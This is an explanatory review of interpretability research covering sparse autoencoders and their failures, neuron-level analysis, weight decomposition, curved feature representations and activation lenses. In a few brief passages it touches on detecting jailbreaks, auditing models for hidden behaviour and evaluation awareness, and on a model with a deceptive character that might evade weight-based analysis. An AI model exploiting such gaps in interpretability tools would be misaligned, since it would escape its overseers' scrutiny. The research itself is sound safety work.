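A model's activation may be a compressed version of a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to recover that longer list.

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text, and record the activation h at one layer for every token.
2. Pass h through an encoder, z = σ(Uh + b), which produces a much longer list z. The function σ, in the original design a ReLU, sets most of the entries to zero. Researchers call the entries latents.
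3. Pass z through a decoder, ĥ = Dz + c, which rebuilds the activation. Each column of D is a direction of length 1, so ĥ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its latent, plus a constant c. The columns together form the dictionary.
4. Adjust U, b, D and c to minimise the loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …). The first part penalises a poor reconstruction. The second part penalises active latents, and λ sets how heavily.
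5. Collect the texts on which each latent is active and work out what they have in common. With thousands or millions of latents, researchers usually have a language model write the description. The model then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other texts, and the correlation with its real activity becomes the description's score.

A dictionary that contained the pentagon's five directions could turn the two numbers back into five, with the same risk of collisions. But the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from few parts, so those parts may not be the features that the language model uses. This is why Shi and colleagues reserve the word "latent" for a dictionary entry.

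The researcher has to choose the dictionary size and how many latents may be active at once without knowing how many features there are. Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, has 32,768 latents per layer for activations of 4,096 numbers. Raising λ leaves fewer active latents to interpret but makes the reconstruction worse. Variance explained measures reconstruction quality, here for the whole activation instead of a single feature. If the average squared distance from the activations is 100 to their mean and 29 to their reconstructions, the autoencoder explains 71% of the variance.

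As a side effect, the penalty in step 4 makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate feature strengths. Suppose an activation contains exactly 5 units of one dictionary direction. The latent z should be 5, but the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent is 4.5.

Two later designs avoid the problem by changing σ. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes the number of active latents. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaving values above it unchanged and setting values below it to zero. Its penalty depends on how many latents are active, not on how large they are. Suppose the encoder computes 5, 1.2, 0.4 and −2 for four latents. A ReLU keeps the first three, TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 5, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 keeps the 5 and the 1.2.

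Better reconstruction hasn't reliably made latents easier to interpret. The gated autoencoder, an earlier fix for shrinkage, needed about half as many active latents as the older design to reconstruct activations equally well at many points in the network. But people who rated latents without knowing which design they came from found the gated autoencoder's about as interpretable as the older design's.

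### Anthropic's dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic brought the method to prominence with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Its researchers split the activity of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 latents. Many of the latents were specific to something recognisable, such as DNA sequences or legal language. *Towards Monosemanticity* reported that the latents were easier to interpret than neurons, and that changing them changed the text the model produced.

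In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream at a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others responded to errors in computer code and to sycophantic praise. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and in pictures as well as text.

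Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) retell one of the steering demonstrations in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model answered "Walk". With a latent for transit infrastructure held at five times its normal maximum, it answered "Walk across the bridge".

These results, though chosen examples, made it plausible that researchers could list a model's concepts without deciding in advance what to look for. Anthropic believed that even its largest dictionary was orders of magnitude short of complete, and did not specify exactly what a complete one would contain.

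### What went wrong

The latents depend on the size of the dictionary, which was an early sign of trouble. The smallest Claude dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. This is called feature splitting, and it can be harmless if the larger dictionary draws finer distinctions. Ronge and colleagues tested whether it does, using five latents from a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B whose automatic descriptions all mentioned coffee. For each latent, they chose ten terms that fitted its description better than the others', such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés. The intended latent responded most strongly in only two of the five lists, so the descriptions suggest distinctions that the latents don't make.

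Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks correct on most inputs. Suppose one latent represents words that begin with S and another represents the word "snake". Both should activate on "snake". But the loss penalizes each active latent, and the autoencoder can reduce that penalty by building the S direction into the "snake" latent. The S latent then doesn't activate on "snake", though it still activates on most other S words. Anyone using it to detect S words would miss such cases without warning.

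A change in training can reduce absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders must reconstruct the activation from just the first part of the dictionary, then from a larger part, and so on, so the early latents have to represent general concepts without relying on more specialized latents later in the dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, this cut the absorption score on first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered the variance explained by two percentage points. Matryoshka autoencoders did no better than other designs on models trained on board games, where researchers know the right concepts.

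Many latents also die during training, meaning they stop activating on any input and so stop learning. Of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary, only about 12 million were alive. Shi and colleagues report that without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in large dictionaries can die. OpenAI researchers kept this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, partly by training the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed.

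The most serious problem is coverage, because a dictionary is meant to find concepts that nobody has listed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) generated artificial data from known features and counted how many each autoencoder found. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The pentagon helps explain how an autoencoder can reconstruct data well but miss the true features. All the pentagon's activations lie in a plane, so two perpendicular directions and their opposites can rebuild them perfectly, even if none of the four is a real feature.

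Variance is also a poor guide to which directions matter for a model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary autoencoder that had 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. When they trained an autoencoder to preserve the output and later activations as well, the cluster had two latents. Dictionaries also differ between random seeds, and those fitted to untrained networks can look deceptively meaningful.

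### Steering that misfires

Steering is the usual check on a latent's description, because turning up a latent that represents coffee should push the text towards coffee. Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries and reproduced the basic results. A latent from layer 18, described as mentions of coffee, responded to coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. More abstract latents worked too, including one for grief and regret.

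Other latents didn't match their descriptions. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model didn't use "coffin" and instead used words such as "casket". A latent labelled as Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals". One labelled as climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

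The effect of steering with a latent varied with strength in ways its label did not predict. Without steering, the model named baseball as its favourite sport. With a tennis latent at strength 1 it named soccer, and only at strength 2 did it name tennis. With a latent for the health effects of coffee, the model mentioned coffee at strength 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at strengths 6 and 8, and at 8 its grammar began to break down.

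These failures have more than one possible cause. The "coff" latent behaved consistently, both when it responded to text and when the researchers used it for steering, so the automatic label was at fault, and a better labelling method might have caught the error. The tennis result is harder to explain as a labelling error. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so their results show that failures are easy to find but not how common they are. Failures that are easy to find are already a problem for someone who wants to use a latent as a safety control, because the good latents could not be told from the bad by their descriptions alone.

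### Against probes and prompts

In 2025 several groups tested whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks more than simpler methods do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared probes that used an autoencoder's latents with probes that used the original activations. The latents should have had an advantage in difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels, because they give the probe a short list of meaningful options. Latent-based probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but on average logistic regression on the activations did better in every condition tested. Adding latent-based probes to a pool of ordinary ones also gave no consistent improvement, so the latents supplied little that the other probes lacked.

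In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training, and then tested the probes on new kinds of jailbreak. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and probes restricted to a few latents did worse. The team had expected the restricted probes to generalise better, because they would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

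Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested both detection and steering, with 500 concepts for each task at four places in the Gemma 2 models. For steering, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept into its answer. A language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

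overall = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Any zero makes the whole score zero, so fluent text that ignores the concept scores zero, as does gibberish about the concept. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. For detection, methods such as the difference between two averages did best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

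### The replies

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench tested badly labelled latents, with labels taken from a language model's descriptions. They instead took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas AxBench used one strength for all.

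On several forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training small additions to its weights. With 100 random latents and the original labels, however, steering did roughly as poorly as AxBench had reported, so the choice of latents and labels matters.

This result supports steering with latents less than it may seem to. The LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts, while the new labels were simpler, and prompting also scored higher with them. Prompting still beat steering overall, although their concept scores were close. The method also picks concepts that have a good latent, so it doesn't show that a dictionary will contain whichever concept somebody needs. And it requires labelled examples, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering with latents "controlled damage" and consider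 it useful mainly in research, for checking that a label is right.

Training data may account for part of the poor results. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-2 small had to choose between the names Mary and John. Autoencoders trained on sentences like those in the test performed nearly as well as a dictionary that researchers had built by hand from knowledge of the task. Those trained on general text did worse on every measure, though they had also received less tuning. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a companion to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, allows that some future form of the method may succeed, but separates that hope from the belief that current versions work well.

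A stronger defence is that these comparisons all began with a named concept. When researchers have already chosen a concept, such as harmful intent, and labelled examples of it, a dictionary learned without labels is unlikely to beat a probe trained on those examples. The comparisons provide much less evidence about cases in which nobody knows what to look for.

### Generating hypotheses about unknown behaviour

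Sparse autoencoders remain in use for finding unnamed concepts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves in a worrying way and look at which latents are active in them. Some latents indicate a more general tendency, such as distress or awareness of being evaluated, that nobody was looking for in that transcript. The researchers can then use such a latent as a probe on other transcripts, or include it in a map of how the model arrived at its output.

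A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can help researchers find unnamed concepts even if it is incomplete and some of its labels are wrong, because they only need its latents as leads to test. A false lead wastes time, but a missing latent is worse because nothing in the results will show that it is missing. A search that finds nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there.

The main practical difficulty is the number of activations to look through. If 50 latents are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 25,000 activations, most of which concern grammar or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the residual stream over each conversation turn and training the autoencoder on the averages, which leaves only about 50 active latents per turn.

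The test used Qwen2.5-7B. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant incorrectly answered 95. The most active latents of an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic. The most active latent of the averaged autoencoder was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an investigator would want to know.

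With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the averaged latents gave the better overall description of a turn 77% of the time, but they lost detail. When the judge had to use the latents to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged latents and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often preserve specific words and phrases from the text.

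## Neurons, pieces of the weights and curved shapes as units

A sparse autoencoder's latents are not part of the original model. Researchers have to train a second network to get them, they change with the size of the dictionary, and the reconstructions built from them leave something out. Neurons avoid these drawbacks because they are already in the model, and anyone who runs it can record exactly what each one contributes. Researchers tried neurons first, but many had given up on them by 2023.

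### Why neurons looked hopeless

The best-known example of this problem is a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* cites two results from 2023. In the one-layer model of Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

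The usual explanation was superposition, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several features for other reasons. Suppose two neurons represent just two features, one along (0.6, 0.8) and the other along (0.8, −0.6). The directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and there is no superposition, yet both neurons respond to both features.

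### What one neuron adds

Neurons in most current models are slightly more complicated than those in GPT-2, because each has a gate. If x is the vector that enters the feed-forward part, then

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and the neuron adds activation × w to the residual stream. The vectors g, u and w are the neuron's own weights, so they are the same for every input. The function SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^−t) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

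Suppose g · x is 4 and u · x is −2. SiLU(4) is about 3.93, so the activation is about −7.9 and the neuron adds about −7.9w. If g · x were −4, SiLU would give about −0.07 and the activation would be only about 0.14. The gate controls whether the neuron has much effect, and when the gate is open, the sign of u · x determines whether the neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of w. Since the two can serve different purposes, researchers often describe a neuron's positive and negative "poles" separately.

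Describing a neuron or a pole requires looking at the texts that activate it. OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023) automated this work. One language model writes a description, and another, the simulator, predicts the neuron's activations from that description. Others later used the same method to label and score the latents of sparse autoencoders.

Suppose the description is "mentions of the Titanic", and the neuron's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. If a simulator predicts 0, 1, 9, 0 and 0, the correlation between the predicted and real activations is about 0.95. The score depends heavily on which passages are used. A description can score well on the strongest activations and badly on the weaker ones, which are far more common.

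The procedure soon became inexpensive. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to describe neurons, and published its descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics.

### The return to neurons

Earlier pessimism about neurons as units may have come partly from measuring the wrong activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used the output of the feed-forward part, where the neurons' contributions are already added together. The researchers used the neurons' own activations instead. They expected these to be better units because the gate acts on each neuron separately, whereas nothing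 in the architecture gives a special role to the individual entries of the output vector.

Their test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers ranked the units by estimated influence, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their averages. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

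faithfulness = (preference with the kept units − preference with none) / (preference of the full model − preference with none)

Explaining the model's behavior took about a hundredth as many neurons as feed-forward outputs. With a better method of estimating influence, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, matching the latents of a sparse autoencoder. However, the test sentences followed fixed templates, and the model only had to choose between two forms of a verb. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons for the steps from a city to its state to the state's capital, but that task requires only a short chain of facts. Neither result shows that a few hundred neurons could account for something like a long argument or a plan to deceive.

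Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The essay reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses during training that branch off from its existing ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. The explanation is plausible but loose, because a person can connect almost any two topics with enough intermediate steps. A convincing test would be to predict a neuron's new uses before looking for them.

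The evidence from image models is more direct. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, without changing its size or training data, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Across versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds, but these neurons did not mix unrelated things. If these results hold generally, the cat-and-car neuron was largely the result of poor network design. Poor design may also help explain an opposite result from AlexNet, an even older image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found AlexNet's neurons less complete and harder to interpret than its principal components, the perpendicular directions along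 which activations vary most.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire followed with the measurements in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass, the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose by only 2.9%.

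They then looked at which earlier units drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its strong activations into "modes", each containing activations that worked in the same way. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that there were exceptions and that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote the descriptions, running experiments on each neuron as they went. A judge model given only a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a stricter test, the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the loss increase that the best possible simulation could recover. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation could recover 0.08,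 then simulating from the description would recover about 0.058. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with an inaccurate description.

Later in November, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the output. They translated the vectors w into words with the Jacobian lens, which relates activations to the tokens they make more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

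One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture of computer security and religion if we judge it by the texts that activate it, but it has one simple use if we judge it by what it adds. Its automated description leaves out that use.

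Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were still spread out, and many neurons usually had to be changed before the model got one wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. This is a more encouraging result than Nanda's team got in 2023, when they tried to work out how Pythia looks up an athlete's sport. It is still easier to recognise what the neurons contribute than to explain how their contributions add up to the right answer.

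In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons picked by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped in audits for hidden behaviour.

### How clean is clean?

The three studies count different things, so their figures support one another less than they seem to. Cammarata counts poles with one main job, and the number depends on how finely one divides jobs, since closely related idioms in two languages could be one job or two. Shone and Dunlap count occasions when a neuron adds two unrelated concepts together, so a neuron with unrelated uses on different occasions would not raise their count.

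Weak activations matter too. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. The label "Titanic" is nearly perfect if only the strong activations count. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus on strong activations with evidence that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

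In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) checked how far this sparsity extends. The Goodfire team had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but had not pruned another expert that is active on every token. If that expert's neurons are counted, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, staying within the same 2.9% rise in loss requires 12% of them.

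The group then applied that limit to 23 open models. Within each family of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
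| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

For Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. At 21.5%, someone studying how the largest Gemma 3 predicts a single token would have 286,000 labels to read, even if every neuron had a perfect label. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that most neurons have one main job, and these figures do not contradict it.

The 95% accuracy figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. A judge could separate passages about the Titanic from random passages without knowing whether the neuron responds to the ship, the film or shipwrecks in general. Ronge and colleagues found a latent for the letters "coff" that was wrongly labelled "references to coffee", and that label might well pass the same test. A much harder test would use passages that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. The simulation result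 is better evidence, since it requires the right activation on each token and measures the effect on the model.

The results may also depend on which texts the researchers used. Shone and Dunlap cite work from 2021 in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a description is most useful when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and lists cases worth testing, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. People who want interpretability for safety care about these cases. Until someone tests them, the evidence supports only the conclusion that, on fairly ordinary text, the strong activations of most neurons in these models have a main use that a person can describe.

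### Splitting the weights into pieces

Even a complete account of neurons would leave out attention, which has no neurons. Some researchers therefore look for units in the weights, which carry out the computation and are present in every part of the network.

Reading the weights directly is hard, even for someone who knows all the features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe one reason in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Features share the limited space of the residual stream, so two unrelated features can still have a large weight between them. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31. A unit that adds feature 1 therefore has a connection of strength 0.31 to a unit that responds to feature 2, whether or not that connection is useful to the network.

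Parameter decomposition gets round this by judging weights by their effect. It splits them into pieces and looks for a split in which each input needs only a few. The most developed version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where each U and V is a vector and Δ is a small remainder. Given an input x, the first piece multiplies U₁ by the single number V₁ · x. It therefore responds to one direction and adds along one other, much as a neuron does.

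The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) is the sum of two pieces, one with V = (1, 0) and U = (2, 1), the other with V = (0, 1) and U = (0, 3). The input (5, 0) gives (10, 5), all of it from the first piece, so removing the second piece doesn't change the output for this input. A matrix in a trained model can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

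A matrix can be split like this in endless ways, and training has to find a useful one. A second network looks at each token and gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply each piece by a number between its g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. The model's output should hardly change whichever numbers they choose. Training favors splits that meet this requirement with as little total importance as possible, and adds a penalty for pieces that are important too often.

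The requirement covers every combination of numbers because removing all the unimportant pieces together can be misleading. Suppose one piece adds 5 to some value and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the value unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. Trying every combination is impossible, so the researchers used random ones and also had an optimiser search for the most damaging. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, after this search.

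The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. Of the 38,912 pieces they allowed, 9,972 ended up in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. The number in use changed little when they allowed half as many pieces or four times as many, so the method seems to avoid the feature splitting of sparse autoencoders. In attention, one piece responded to forms of "to be" and another to the word "it". Most attention pieces were spread over several heads. The researchers also used what they had learned about the pieces to edit the model's predictions of emoticons by hand.

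The pieces reproduce the whole model less well. The last column of the table gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| What the rebuilt model uses | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
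| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.84 is less than 5%, but this model had the higher loss about a quarter of the way through training. Late in training, small improvements in loss take a lot of compute, so the 2.9% rise in Goodfire's neuron experiment may also mean a substantial loss of ability, though the figures don't carry over directly to a model hundreds of times larger. The decomposition also breaks down under a long enough search for damaging combinations. After 20 steps of search the output is still recognisable, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that by 160 steps it bears little relation to the original. The paper adds that complete robustness might not be desirable, so it is unclear how much of this counts as failure.

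The model has 4 × 3,072 = 12,288 neurons, more than all the pieces in use, including those in attention, which bears on the neuron dispute. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes the low number of feed-forward pieces as a reason to expect superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. This argument depends on the quality of the decomposition, and pieces that recover 8–27% of the training compute may have missed a good deal.

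The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. A commenter on LessWrong objected that it relies on each piece of the weights affecting few tokens, whereas the most important mechanisms may be active on many. For example, a model trained to have a deceptive character might use the mechanisms for that character nearly all the time. A respondent conceded that the method would have trouble separating mechanisms in the same layer that are all active on every token.

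The other obstacle is the amount of compute needed. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce it by looking only for the pieces that handle chosen inputs and letting one large catch-all piece handle everything else. From a small transformer they extracted a submodel that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead factors each matrix into units with few incoming and outgoing connections, and the method has been tested on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. At equal fidelity, its units gave a better balance of circuit size and quality than learned sparse replacements did. One variant needs only the weights and no text.

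### Features that are not single directions

Each neuron, latent or rank-one piece corresponds to a single direction, and methods such as sparse autoencoders also assume that an activation is the sum of its features. That assumption can fail. Suppose a model represents "rabbit" as "furry" plus "small". A probe could find all three directions, and later layers could use them. But a dictionary that lists all three and gives each a strength of 1 rebuilds the activation at twice its true size. To rebuild it correctly at that strength, the dictionary has to leave out either the animal or its attributes, even if the model uses both.

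Some features need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0), each later day is another 360° / 7 ≈ 51.4° around the circle, which puts Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), equally close to Monday. Adding two days is then a turn of 102.9°, which takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday. If the days lay on a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the model would need a special rule for the end of the week. When the researchers moved the activation to another place on the circle, the models' answers to questions like "What is two days after Monday?" changed accordingly.

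The circle also keeps the days further apart than a straight line would. If no vector can be longer than 1, seven evenly spaced points on a line are at most 0.33 apart, while neighbours on the circle are 0.87 apart. For the same reason, the representation of a quantity that doesn't repeat, such as the number of characters in a line of text, can also be curved.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied such a case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text that has a fixed line width, which requires computing whether the next word fits. If the width is 50 characters and the line already has 44, "basketball" has to go on the next line. They found that the model represents the character count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Nearby counts have similar vectors, but the curve makes them easier to tell apart than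 a straight line would. Attention heads rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width, so that the two match best when the count is slightly below the width. A strong match therefore signals that the line is nearly full.

A sparse autoencoder splits the curve into a family of latents, each active over a range of character counts. The latents' labels can all be correct, for example "around 40 characters into the line", but a list of them doesn't show that the latents lie in order along one curve or that the model works by rotating it. Someone with only the list would have to notice that the latents belong together before looking for the curve.

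## Translating activations into words

With neurons, latents and pieces of the weights, researchers first find the units and then label them. Newer tools translate a single activation directly into words. A lens returns a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about the activation. A natural language autoencoder writes a short description of the activation without needing a question.

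### Lenses

The logit lens applies a transformer's last step, unembedding, to a vector from an intermediate layer. It multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This works fairly well in late layers, where the vector is already close to its final value. In earlier layers, the model may represent the same concepts along different directions, and the listed tokens are often word fragments.

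The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, but each map is trained to match the model's final prediction. On a prompt that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens put "red" at the top of the list from the early-middle layers onwards and pushed "Mars", the step that led to the answer, further down.

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It relies on measuring how a small change to an activation would change the model's present and later outputs. For each layer ℓ the researchers computed

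J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

and then obtained the readout from

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same or a later position t′. The derivative is the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in the earlier vector changes slightly. W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

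The average covers all pairs of positions in 1,000 sequences of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes what a direction generally makes the model likely to say with how the model is using that direction in the prompt. Suppose a small push along some direction always raises the score of "spider" by 0.5. On a prompt about legs, the same push also raises "eight" by 0.6, and on a prompt about homes, it raises "web" by 0.6. Someone who looked only at the prompt about legs would conclude that the direction means "eight". In an average over ten prompts that each use the concept differently, the increase for "spider" stays at 0.5, while the increase for each of the other words falls to 0.06.

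Later positions matter because of early lookups like the one at "Jordan", where "basketball" is unlikely to come next but likely to appear soon after. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda notes that versions of the lens restricted to a single position only slightly outperform the logit lens on the paper's tests.

### Swapping a concept the model never says

One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8. In the middle layers the J-lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model was using it, the researchers exchanged the amount of "spider" in the activation for the amount of "ant". If V is the matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for the two words, the swap is

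c = V⁺h, then h′ = h + V(c swapped − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each direction in the activation, even when the two directions overlap. In the simplest case, "spider" lies along the first axis and "ant" along the second, so the swap changes the activation (4, 1, 7) to (1, 4, 7) and leaves everything else unchanged. When the swap was made at every token, the model answered 6.

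The same procedure changed a rhyme the model had planned. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model finished the couplet with "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the second line had begun. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned rhyme had affected the model's choice of earlier words.

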